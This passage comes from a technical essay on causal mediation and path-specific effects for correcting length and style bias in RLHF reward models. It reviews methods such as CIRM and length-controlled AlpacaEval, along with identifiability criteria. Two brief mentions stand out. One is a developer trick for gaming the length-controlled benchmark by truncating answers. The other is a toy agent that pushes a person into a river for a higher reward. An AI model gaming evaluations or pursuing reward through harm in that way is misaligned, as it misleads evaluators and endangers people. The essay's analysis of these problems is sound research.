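A second difference is that a response has no interests, so a low score can't wrong it the way an unfair decision wrongs an applicant. A bad scoring rule can harm only the people who later read the policy's answers. One defense of path-specific rules is that some influences, such as that of race on admission through access to coaching, are wrong in themselves whatever the results. This defense is weaker for responses, because it would be odd to say that the influence of tables on a score is wrong in itself. A path-specific reward therefore has to be justified by the answers it leads to, and if a cruder rule leads to equally good ones, there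 is no reason to prefer the complicated rule. However, researchers can run experiments on responses that would be impossible with applicants, such as removing the tables from a thousand responses and showing the two versions to different raters.

Whether a reward model may use a feature can also depend on the prompt, because each prompt sets a new task. An employer, by contrast, can decide once for each job whether a strength test is fair. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect users to want a longer answer to requests such as "Explain to me like I'm five" and a direct answer to a question about what makes garlic spicy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether human preferences are independent of length, partly because some users explicitly ask for more detail.

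Much of this variation can go into the equations instead of the list of permitted arrows. In the table example, T already makes the help from a table depend on the content. Similarly, the equations would include a path from length through compliance to reward that has an effect only when the prompt sets a limit, such as 200 words. But some prompts seem to change what is permissible. Someone who asks for a sales pitch or a poster wants it to impress, so the path through impression should be permitted. The set of permitted arrows would then have to be a function g(x) of the prompt x, and someone would have to choose that function.

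### How close published methods come

Most published corrections act on a surface feature as a whole. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026), for example, uses pairs of responses that differ in style to find the internal features of a reward model that respond to style, and suppresses them whenever the model scores a response. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of a benchmark, where the better response has the plainer style. But it would also remove the credit a response gets for including a table, whether or not the table is useful.

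*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in terms closer to path-specific effects. It studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and names one wanted path, step → correctness → score, and one unwanted path, step → length → score. The correction subtracts both a penalty proportional to length and a learned estimate of the length bias. When the corrected model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem in the MATH500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 49.2 percent and the chosen solutions were 44 percent shorter.

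Removing length completely makes sense on their graph, where length affects the score only through the unwanted path. But they note that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, which suggests that the graph leaves something out. The omission may matter little in mathematics, where correctness is most important, but more in explanations written for a beginner.

Two methods might look like counterexamples, because they keep some of length's influence on purpose. Bu and colleagues split the reward into a quality part q and a length part l, and add the length part back with a weight p that depends on the prompt:

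r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

On WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons, their model matched the human choice in 63.2 percent of pairs, compared with 62.2 percent for an uncorrected model and 57.9 percent for ODIN, which separates out the length part and discards it. Weighting length by prompt therefore avoids much of the damage from removing it everywhere. But p(x) is a single number for each prompt, so it gives the length part the same weight whether the extra words help the reader or merely look thorough. Any distinction between the two must come from the quality part.

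The other candidate is by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They add training examples that compare two prompts for one response, where the usual examples compare two responses to one prompt. The chance that response y suits prompt x₁ better than prompt x₂ is

P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | y) = σ(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y))

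One of the two prompts contains a length requirement. The response is the same for both, so its length alone cannot decide the comparison, and the model has to learn how length relates to the request. Cai and colleagues report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions. The method could be described as opening the route from length through compliance to reward, but it reduces the general influence of length rather than blocking another specific route. For a prompt without a length requirement, it does not distinguish length that helps the reader from length that impresses the rater. None of the methods found so far makes that distinction, or the corresponding one for formatting.

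The closest formal work applies the idea to actions instead of responses. Farquhar and colleagues train agents on a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effect on the reward only along paths that avoid a "delicate" part of the environment, meaning a part that designers do not want the agent to use as a means. In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific agent computes its rewards as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

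However, removing the incentive to cause an effect does not remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a policy trained on a path-specific reward would still impress readers with the tables it used to help them, even though it would gain nothing from impressing them.

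## At what value should a blocked feature be held?

When we block a feature's influence, we must also choose a reference value for it. In the table example, using plain prose (S = 0) as the reference was harmless because we blocked only the arrow S → R. Using a table (S = 1) instead would add 0.8 to every response's score and leave every comparison unchanged.

The choice starts to matter when we block all of layout's influence, as most published corrections try to do, because it can then change which response wins. With both responses in plain prose, A gets 3.0 and B gets 3.4, so B wins. With both in tables, A gets 3 + 1 + 0.8 = 4.8 and B gets 3.4 + 0.8 = 4.2, so A wins.

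### Four effects of choosing one response over another

The formal definitions show where the disagreement comes from. We treat the choice of response as the cause and its layout as a mediator. Let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is m, and let M(x) be the value the mediator naturally takes when the cause is x. Pearl defines the effects below for a change from a comparison condition x₀ to a new condition x₁. In the example, x₀ is response B, written in prose, and x₁ is response A, which has a table.

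| Effect | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(x₁, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))] | 4.8 − 3.4 = 1.4 |
| Controlled direct effect, m = prose | E[Y(x₁, m)] − E[Y(x₀, m)] | 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4 |
| Controlled direct effect, m = table | E[Y(x₁, m)] − E[Y(x₀, m)] | 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6 |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))] | 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4 |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))] | 4.2 − 3.4 = 0.8 |

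The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one stated value for everyone, while the natural direct effect holds it at the value it would have had under the comparison condition. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without it the patient would take no aspirin. It has a controlled direct effect at any dose of aspirin that lets it work.

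In the example, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.4, while the total effect is 1.4. The remaining 1.0 is an interaction, a benefit to the reader that appears only when A's content and a table occur together. Because of this interaction, there is no single answer to how much of A's lead is due to layout. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total gives 1.8 with prose as the reference value and 0.8 with a table. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that this difference has no meaningful causal interpretation when cause and mediator interact.

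*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's finer split, which gives interactions their own terms. With prose as the reference value, A's lead of 1.4 consists of −0.4 from content alone, 0.8 from layout alone and 1.0 from content and layout together. A fourth term, the gap between the natural and the controlled direct effect, is zero here because B is already in prose. It would be −1.0 with a table as the reference value.

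In this example, the split separates the table's impression on the rater (0.8) from its help to the reader (1.0) only because B's content gains nothing from a table and every table impresses the rater by the same amount. If B's reader also learned something from a table, that help would count as part of the effect of layout alone.

### When any reference value will do

Suppose a score is the sum of one part that depends on content and one that depends on style, r(c, s) = a(c) + b(s). At any reference value s*, the difference between two responses is then

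r(A, s*) − r(B, s*) = a(A) − a(B)

The style part cancels, so every reference value gives the same differences and the same ranking. Similarly, Pearl notes that in linear systems the direct effect does not depend on the value at which the mediator is held. In nonlinear systems the effect generally depends on that value, and he advises choosing one that represents the policy under study.

If the score also contains an interaction h(c, s), the difference gains the term h(A, s*) − h(B, s*). In the example, h is S·T, and A's lead is −0.4 + s*. The winner changes with s* because the interaction term can exceed B's 0.4-point advantage in content. If B had Q = 4.5, it would win at either value, by 1.5 points in prose and 0.5 in a table.

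A developer can check how much the choice of reference value matters by scoring the same pairs at two or three values. If a pair has the same winner at every value, the developer doesn't need to choose between them for that pair. The winner may change when a stylistic feature, such as a table, helps some content more than other content. The reference value probably matters least for features such as exclamation marks, which hardly anyone would defend.

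### Borrowing the other response's layout

The natural direct effect seems to avoid the choice of a reference value, because it takes that value from the pair itself. In medicine, this effect is hard to measure. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, point out that nobody can give a treated person the mediator value they would have had without treatment, because nobody knows that value. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* concludes that no experiment could test natural effects, though one could in principle test controlled effects. Responses don't have this problem, because an editor can read both, see B's layout and try to give it to A.

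If a reward model scores the first response with the layout of the second, the winner can depend on which response is listed first. When A is first, it loses its table, and B wins by 3.4 to 3.0. When B is first, it gains a table, and A wins by 4.8 to 4.2.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that there are generally two natural direct effects, which differ in which condition supplies the mediator's value. They don't consider this a weakness, since it shows that the assumption that a total effect splits into two separate parts is arbitrary. They advise choosing according to the research question, or reporting both. In some applications the choice is obvious. Pearl finds the natural direct effect in an American court's test for job discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything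 else" means the facts about that employee. But two responses to a prompt have equal standing, so there is no reason to take the layout from one rather than the other.

One could compute both versions and average them. A would then lead B by (−0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.1 points in either order. But the averaged verdicts can contradict each other once there are three responses:

- B is in prose, with Q = 3.4 and content that does not suit a table.
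- A′ has A's content but is in prose, with Q = 3 and T = 1.
- D is in a table, with Q = 3.45 and content that does not suit one.

B beats A′ by 0.4, since both are in prose. A′ beats D by 0.05, the average of a loss by 0.45 in prose and a win by 0.55 in tables. D beats B by 0.05 in either layout. These preferences form a cycle, but a reward model gives each response a single number, and no three numbers can produce a cycle.

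With a fixed reference value, each response has one score, r(c, s*), however many others we compare it with. The scores put all the responses in a consistent order, but the order depends on the reference value we choose.

### Which fixed value?

Sometimes the situation determines the value. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a city whose program to prevent childhood injuries works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. The city then passes a law that caps water temperature at 120°F and sends technicians to every home. To decide whether to keep the program, the city needs to know the controlled direct effect at 120°F, because that will soon be the temperature everywhere. Similarly, if a language model's interface displays only plain text, its readers will never see a table, so S = 0 is the right reference value and response A should lose.

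An ordinary chat window imposes no such value, so the developer has to pick one. Zero has a clear meaning for features a response can do without, such as bold text, but it isn't useful for length, because a response of zero length has no content to judge. Holding a feature at zero also favors content that doesn't need the feature, which is why B wins in prose.

The median of a collection of responses also works for length, and it describes a typical response. But the reward then depends on the collection, so a developer who adds a batch of technical reports may change the reference value and some of the winners without changing the reward model. For a feature that is either present or absent, a small change in the collection can also flip the median. In the example, the winner changes from B to A when the share of collected responses with tables rises from 49 to 51 percent.

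Using the whole distribution avoids the jump. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) defines a direct effect in which the mediator is drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. The controlled direct effect is the special case in which the distribution is a single point. If a share p of the draws are tables, A's average score is 3 + 1.8p and B's is 3.4 + 0.8p, so A scores higher once p exceeds 0.4. At p = 0.45, A leads by 3.81 to 3.76, although the median layout is prose. The researcher must justify the distribution and score each response at several values, since a single draw per response could put one in a table and leave the other in prose.

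Another option is to use the style of a baseline, such as a standard model's answer to the same prompt. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, study this rule for choosing among any set of options. They give option x the score

θ(x) = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z | x₀)

where z is a value of the mediator and x₀ is the baseline. Every option thus receives the baseline's distribution of mediator values. They applied the rule to 3.16 million displays of online advertisements, with the visibility of an ad's position on the page as the mediator. Of ten ads, the one that people clicked most often had appeared in the top position 23.7 percent of the time. When every ad received the baseline's positions, another ad came out ahead, which had appeared there only 9.9 percent of the time.

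In one of their simulations with four options, however, each of the three baselines produced a different winner, and in two cases the winner was the baseline itself. Something similar could happen with language models if each one writes content that suits its own style. The choice of baseline would then have to be justified, and the baseline also has to answer every prompt in the training data.

Finally, the value could depend on the prompt, such as a table for a comparison of phone plans and prose for an account of a failed treaty. This keeps the order consistent, because a reward model only compares responses to the same prompt. But the value must not depend on the response. If we used a table wherever a response's content suits one, A would get 4.8 and B would get 3.4, which are the uncorrected scores. Deciding what each prompt calls for is harder. A program that learned this from raters'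 votes could easily bring back the raters' liking for tables.

### Equal length on a leaderboard

The best-known use of a reference value is in a benchmark for language models. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, judges each answer against one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They describe length as an undesirable mediator and base their method on ways of estimating a controlled direct effect. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

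P(m beats b on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(d/sd) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)

Here m is the model, b the baseline, x the instruction, d the difference in length between the two answers, and sd the standard deviation of that difference. The θ terms represent each model's general strength, and each model has its own length coefficient φ. Because tanh flattens for large values, a very long answer gains little from further words. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the models differently.

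The length-controlled win rate sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the remaining predictions over all the instructions. A model still scores 50 percent against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60 percent into one of 40 percent. The method avoids the order problem because it assumes that, for a given pair of models, a given difference in length shifts the log-odds equally on every instruction. It therefore can't distinguish helpful length from padding. Because φ differs between models, ranking them at another common difference, such as 500 characters longer than the baseline, could produce a different order.

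To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as briefly as possible, in their normal way, or in as much detail as possible. Depending only on this request, the baseline model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Across all the models, the relative spread fell from 25 to 10 percent. In percentage points, the range narrowed less for Claude 2.1, from 9.2–24.4 to 18.2–30.3, and widened slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 5.4 to 6.2 points, around a higher average. Some of the remaining spread may be legitimate, since models asked to be brief leave out content as well as words.

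Length control also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this gain is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The gain suggests that the automatic judge had given more weight to length than people do. It doesn't show that length bias has gone, because the people who vote may like long answers too.

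A developer can game this correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and keeping only the excellent ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This trick left GPT-4 with a raw win rate of 3.7 percent but raised its length-controlled rate to 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness first. The penalty reduced the gamed rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw one. The predicted rate is a guess in this case because the data contain no bad answers of normal length.

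Two simpler corrections did worse on most measures. Computing separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and then averaging them gave a correlation of 0.95, and the truncation trick gained 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96, and the trick gained only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression. But the result is no longer a win rate, so two models' scores against each other may not add up to 100 percent.

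Length control was designed to rank models, though Dubois and colleagues suggest that the same adjustment could be used in training. Researchers still report the measure, as Shinoda and colleagues did in 2026 when evaluating their own correction. It rests on the assumption that one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. That is reasonable for judging which of two models is stronger, but less reasonable when a user asked for a short answer and received a long one.

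### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues apply a reference value inside the reward model. Their three-step method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), covers five features: length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of a response's words that also occur in the prompt.

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, and record the activity of every neuron after the last word.
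2. For each feature, select the k neurons whose activity has the highest rank correlation with the feature and the k with the lowest.
3. Whenever the model scores a response, replace the activity of the selected neurons with their medians over the 500 examples.

If m(x) is the activity of these neurons for response x, the ordinary model compares r(x₁, m(x₁)) with r(x₂, m(x₂)). CIRM compares r(x₁, m*) with r(x₂, m*), where m* contains the medians, so the difference is a controlled direct effect. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero and, separately, replacing m(x₁) with m(x₂), which gives a natural direct effect. They report that medians did best on reward-model benchmarks but give no figures for this comparison. The result is plausible because zero activity may be an unusual state for a neuron that is normally active, and using one response's activity for the other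 brings back the order problem.

The experiments tested CIRM on two reward models. It fixed 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, and 0.085 percent in FsfairX, which has 7 billion. The experiments also compared CIRM with two methods that correct only for length. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character from the score. The regression baseline estimates the part of the score that length predicts, using a curve fitted to responses of similar length, and subtracts it.

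RM-Bench, the second benchmark in the table below, tests style directly. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy part and the plainer style in the hard part. For the AlpacaEval columns, each reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, trained on these choices.

| Reward model and correction | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench overall | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
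|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 88.96 | 86.68 | 45.68 | 67.95 | 37.53 | 47.47 |
| GRM, length penalty | 89.13 | 84.00 | 51.25 | 68.94 | 44.49 | 40.18 |
| GRM, regression | 88.71 | 69.52 | 66.96 | 68.89 | 39.77 | 47.59 |
| GRM, CIRM | 89.13 | 86.18 | 47.59 | 68.55 | 41.89 | 50.13 |
| FsfairX, none | 86.68 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 | 37.78 | 49.74 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 89.67 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 | 44.03 | 46.88 |
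| FsfairX, regression | 90.08 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 | 43.11 | 47.07 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 86.80 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 | 39.49 | 51.19 |

Many of CIRM's changes are tiny. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, and Shinoda and colleagues set 500 of them aside, so the gains of 0.17 and 0.12 points amount to about three or four more correct verdicts. When the better response was shorter, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93 to 78.02 percent, while the length penalty raised it to 85.12 and the regression to 85.95.

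The results on RM-Bench are similar. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on the easy and hard parts. CIRM narrowed the gap between them from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and slightly widened it from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. The regression almost closed the gap for GRM but overcorrected FsfairX, which then did 20 points better when the better response was the plainer one. As Shinoda and colleagues emphasize, CIRM broadly does improve some results without the usual loss on others, but much of the reason seems to be that it leaves most of the bias in place.

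The AlpacaEval results are more favorable. With Llama, CIRM raised both the raw and length-controlled win rates for both reward models, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. With Gemma-2-9B, it raised three of the four win rates by 0.4 to 2.4 points and lowered the other by 0.6. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate more than CIRM did in all four pairings of language model and reward model, but it lowered the raw rate by 2.9 to 7.3 points. Part of that loss may be harmless, because the raw rate favors longer responses. The standard error of a single win rate on 805 instructions can reach 1.8 points, so chance could account for the smaller changes.

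It's also unclear whether less bias produced the gains. The preferred response was longer than the rejected one in 63.2 percent of FsfairX's training pairs without correction and in 63.4 percent with CIRM. Its preference for bold text also grew slightly. Llama still did better after training on the CIRM version's pairs. Reduced bias is a more convincing explanation for GRM, where the share of pairs with a longer winner fell from 54.9 to 51.7 percent with CIRM. The length penalty lowered that share to 25.7 percent, which looks like overcorrection.

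### Do those neurons carry only style?

CIRM's causal interpretation depends on the selected neurons mediating style and nothing else, which correlation can't establish. A neuron that responds to useful detail will also correlate with length, and holding it fixed would remove both signals. CIRM also selects the top and bottom k neurons however weak their correlation, and Shinoda and colleagues tuned k for each feature on the same 500 examples.

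Most of the selected neurons are in the early layers of the network, which fits the idea that they register surface features. The results for paragraph breaks are evidence against that idea. If the neurons had encoded only a preference for paragraph breaks, holding them at a fixed value should have raised accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer breaks. Instead, accuracy on those pairs fell from 90.68 to 89.61 percent for GRM and from 75.63 to 74.91 percent for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections for different features interfere with one another.

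The opposite error is that the "direct" effect may still contain some style, because the rest of the network processes the whole text and can encode its length in other neurons. Fixing each neuron at its own median may also create a combination of activities that no real response would produce, and the score for that combination has no obvious meaning. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) reviews work that uses natural direct and indirect effects to find the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, and concludes that fully rigorous methods for intervening on those parts do not yet exist.

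Edited responses would provide a better test than correlation. Neurons that carry only style should change when an editor reformats a response without changing its content, but stay the same when the editor replaces a correct claim with a false one of the same length and format.

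## When can preference data tell the paths apart?

The calculations so far started from known equations for comprehension and rating. A developer usually has only comparisons and must infer the paths from them. Data and assumptions identify a quantity if together they leave only one possible value for it. To prove that a quantity isn't identified, it is enough to find two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce exactly the same data but give the quantity different values. More data of the same kind can't show which value is correct, because both models predict the same data.

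### What comparisons identify

The total effect of replacing one response with another is the easiest quantity to identify. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions for identifying it. First, a rater's recorded choice must be the one the rater would make about that pair of texts. Second, no unrecorded factor may affect both which texts a rater sees and which the rater prefers. Third, every combination of texts to be compared must have some chance of occurring. Under these conditions, win rates measure causal effects, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into differences in score.

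Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so comparisons can't determine a shift b(x) added to all the scores for a prompt x. A response and its version without a table answer the same prompt, so b(x) cancels from any effect of layout. Lamparth and colleagues note that the shift also leaves the best policy unchanged under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the prompt can still affect which response is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect the ideal answer to be more concise for a summary than for creative writing, and adding a constant for each prompt can't represent that.

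The condition about unrecorded influences often fails because many preference datasets come from users who rate answers to their own questions. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers more than laypeople do. Suppose experts prefer the technical answer 80 percent of the time and laypeople 30 percent of the time. If experts write 90 percent of the niche questions, the technical answer wins 75 percent of the comparisons. If the same questions went to a random sample of users, 10 percent of them experts, it would win only 35 percent. A reward model trained on the first dataset would favor jargon even when a patient asks the question.

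Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this confounding. Recording each rater's expertise and estimating preferences separately for each level of expertise would also remove it, provided that both kinds of rater see both kinds of answer. Even then, a table could help beginners understand but mainly impress experts, and a single average would hide this difference.

### The mediation formula

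Splitting a total effect into paths requires stronger assumptions than estimating it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains these assumptions with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops might improve mental health partly by helping people find work. Let a be 1 for the workshops and 0 for the booklet, let M be whether the person finds a job, and let Y be a mental health score.

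Natural direct and indirect effects both depend on the average of Y(1, M(0)). This is the score of people who attend the workshops but have the jobs, or lack of jobs, that they would have had with only the booklet. The mediation formula calculates such averages from observable quantities:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_c Σ_m E[Y | a, m, c] · P(m | a′, c) · P(c)

Here c stands for measured background variables, such as depression before the trial. Among people with the same background, the formula takes the average score at each value of the mediator under treatment a. It then weights these averages by how often the mediator takes each value under treatment a′. The usual assumptions are:

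- Given c, nothing unmeasured affects both the treatment and the mediator or outcome. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Given c and the treatment, nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome.
- The treatment does not affect any variable in c. This would fail if the workshops increased people's confidence, and confidence affected both their job prospects and their mental health.
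- Given c, Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′).

The last assumption is called cross-world independence, because it relates what a person would do under one treatment to what the same person would do under another. Suppose that after the workshops, having a job would raise the score of half the people by 2 points and leave the rest unchanged, and that half of all people would find a job with only the booklet. The jobs that people would have found with the booklet add 1 point on average to Y(1, M(0)) if these are the same people, and nothing if they are opposite halves. The mediation formula gives 0.5, because it assumes that whether a job would raise someone's score is independent of whether they would find one with the booklet.

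No experiment can show which answer is right, because nobody can go through the trial under both treatments. The assumption is also easy to overlook because it follows automatically from a structural causal model in which the noise terms for M and Y are independent. Steen and Vansteelandt observe that reliance on such models has long hidden it from practitioners.

### The recanting witness criterion

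Some path-specific effects cannot be identified even when the noise terms are independent. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Every variable except headaches affects survival directly.

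To find how AZT would affect survival if painkillers kept the influence they would have had without AZT, we block the arrow from painkillers to survival. This effect is identifiable. The corresponding effect for antibiotics is not, because pneumonia affects survival both directly, along an open path, and through antibiotics, along a blocked one. The calculation therefore depends on how often a patient would have pneumonia with AZT but not without it, and no experiment can observe the same patient under both conditions.

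Avin and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. A path-specific effect of X on Y is unidentifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment, if some variable W between them has all three of these:

1. an open path from X to W
2. an open path from W to Y
3. a blocked path from W to Y.

W is the recanting witness. If the graph has no recanting witness, and no hidden variable affects two others in the graph, experiments identify the effect.

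Now let the cause be which of two language models wrote a response. Each model chooses a style, and the contested paths are

model → style → rating (blocked)

model → style → comprehension → rating (open)

Both paths begin with the arrow from model to style, so style is a recanting witness. To credit a new model for the help its tables give but not for the impression they make, we have to base comprehension on the layout the new model chose, S(1), and at the same time base impression on the layout the old model would have chosen, S(0). The average result can depend on how often the two models would choose the same layout.

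The table example avoids this problem because its equations add the two contributions to the rating. For content that suits a table, the result depends only on how often each model uses one. But a causal graph doesn't guarantee that contributions add. Suppose a table adds 0.8 points for impression only when a table has also helped the rater understand. If each model uses tables in half of its answers, the average contribution is 0.8 times the share of cases where both would use one. That share could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, so the average contribution could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 points.

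Content can be a second recanting witness. The model also chooses the content, which affects comprehension directly and influences whether the response uses a table.

### Two texts are easier than two models

The conflict over style disappears when we compare two particular texts, because we can see both layouts. The missing joint distribution is then a pair of known values. The same is true of a response and its edited version. Even if we put the text between layout and its effects in the graph, both versions exist, and researchers can show either one to raters.

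Comparisons between models are harder to simplify this way, because language models choose their words partly at random. Running both models on a prompt many times shows how often each one uses a table, but not whether the old model would have used one in the particular cases where the new one did. A researcher could assume that the two choices are independent for each prompt, but the answer would then depend partly on that assumption. If each model always uses the same layout for a given prompt, the uncertainty about style disappears.

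Avin and colleagues also prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause itself. Treating an edit of the layout as the cause achieves this. The open path leaves through the arrow from layout to comprehension, and the blocked path through the arrow from layout to rating. For given content, the mediation formula then yields the path-specific reward of the version with a table:

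r_g = Σ_c E[R | S = prose, C = c] · P(C = c | S = table)

Here c is a level of comprehension. In practice, researchers would show each version to different raters and record how much each rater understood. They would average the prose readers' ratings at each level of comprehension and weight each average by the share of table readers who reached that level. Readers of response A's table reach 2.0, and a prose reader at that level would give a rating of 2 · 2.0 = 4.0, the path-specific reward found earlier. Researchers can estimate this number from the data only if some prose readers also reach 2.0.

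Hidden common causes can still prevent identification, and Steen and Vansteelandt describe an extension of the criterion for such cases. Variables connected by hidden common causes form a district, and the effect is unidentifiable if an open path and a blocked path both lead from the cause directly into the same district. For example, a rater's expertise probably affects both comprehension and rating. If nobody records it, comprehension and rating form a district, and the effect would be unidentifiable because the arrow from layout to comprehension is open while the arrow from layout to rating is blocked.

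An additional measurement can sometimes solve this. Suppose a table helps comprehension only by helping readers find the right figure, and researchers record whether each reader finds it. If F is this record, it can replace comprehension in the formula:

r_g = Σ_f E[R | S = prose, F = f] · P(F = f | S = table)

This works even if expertise affects both comprehension and rating, as long as finding the figure affects the rating only through comprehension and expertise doesn't also affect who finds it. The last condition might be nearly true for a price table, but it is much less plausible for a table of laboratory results.

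Data that identify a path-specific effect for a whole population may not identify it for every group within that population. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, give a graph with hidden variables in which the data identify an effect on average but not among people who share a particular characteristic. A developer who wants one rule for beginners and another for experts would need to check whether the data identify the effect for each group.

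### Two explanations for the same ratings

All of this assumes that someone has measured comprehension or a step on the way to it. Preference data contain only texts and choices, and that leaves a more basic ambiguity. The table example used the equations

C = 0.5Q + 0.5·S·T

R = 2C + 0.8·S

where Q is the amount of correct content, S is 1 for a table and T is 1 for content that suits one. Consider these rival equations:

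C = 0.5Q

R = 2C + 0.8·S + S·T

Substituting C into R gives R = Q + 0.8·S + S·T in both models, so they predict the same rating for every response. They also predict the same result for every experiment that edits the text, whether it changes the layout, the content or both. But in the rival model, tables never help anyone understand, and raters are more impressed by a table when the content is of a kind that usually comes in one.

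| | Original equations | Rival equations |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of A with its table | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Rating of A in prose | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rating of B in prose | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Rating of B in a table | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Comprehension of A with its table | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Path-specific reward of A | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Path-specific reward of B | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance that A wins under the rule | 65% | 40% |

In both columns, the rule blocks the arrow from layout to rating and uses prose as the reference value. Under the rival equations, the whole effect of layout is impermissible and the rule favors B. In a third model, C = 0.5Q + 0.5·S·T + 0.4·S and R = 2C. The ratings are again the same, but the whole effect of layout passes through comprehension and is therefore permissible, so the path-specific reward of A is 4.8.

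A comprehension test could distinguish these models, which no number of ratings can do. If readers of A's table understand no more than readers of the same content in prose, the original equations are wrong. Researchers could also make comprehension equal, for example by teaching every rater the content beforehand. A's table would then add 0.8 points to the rating under the original equations and 1.8 under the rival ones.

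Even without such evidence, the data put bounds on A's path-specific reward. A's table adds 1.8 points in total. If neither the help nor the impression can lower a rating, the permissible part is between 0 and 1.8, so A's path-specific reward is between 3.0 and 4.8. A prose response with a reward above 4.8 beats A however we divide the effect, and one below 3.0 loses. B's 3.4 is within that range, so we can't rank that pair from the ratings alone. A developer could train on the pairs that can be ranked using such bounds and pay for comprehension tests only on the others. The bounds would be wider if a table could impress raters while making the content harder to understand.

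### Spurious or relevant?

Much of the literature simply divides features into spurious and relevant ones, but preference data don't fully identify this division either. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward among responses that have the same prompt and match on every other listed feature. In causal terms, a spurious feature has no direct arrow to the true reward and can affect it only through other features on the list. These two definitions agree only if enough combinations of features occur, no unobserved variable is a common cause of the features and the reward, and effects along different paths don't cancel.

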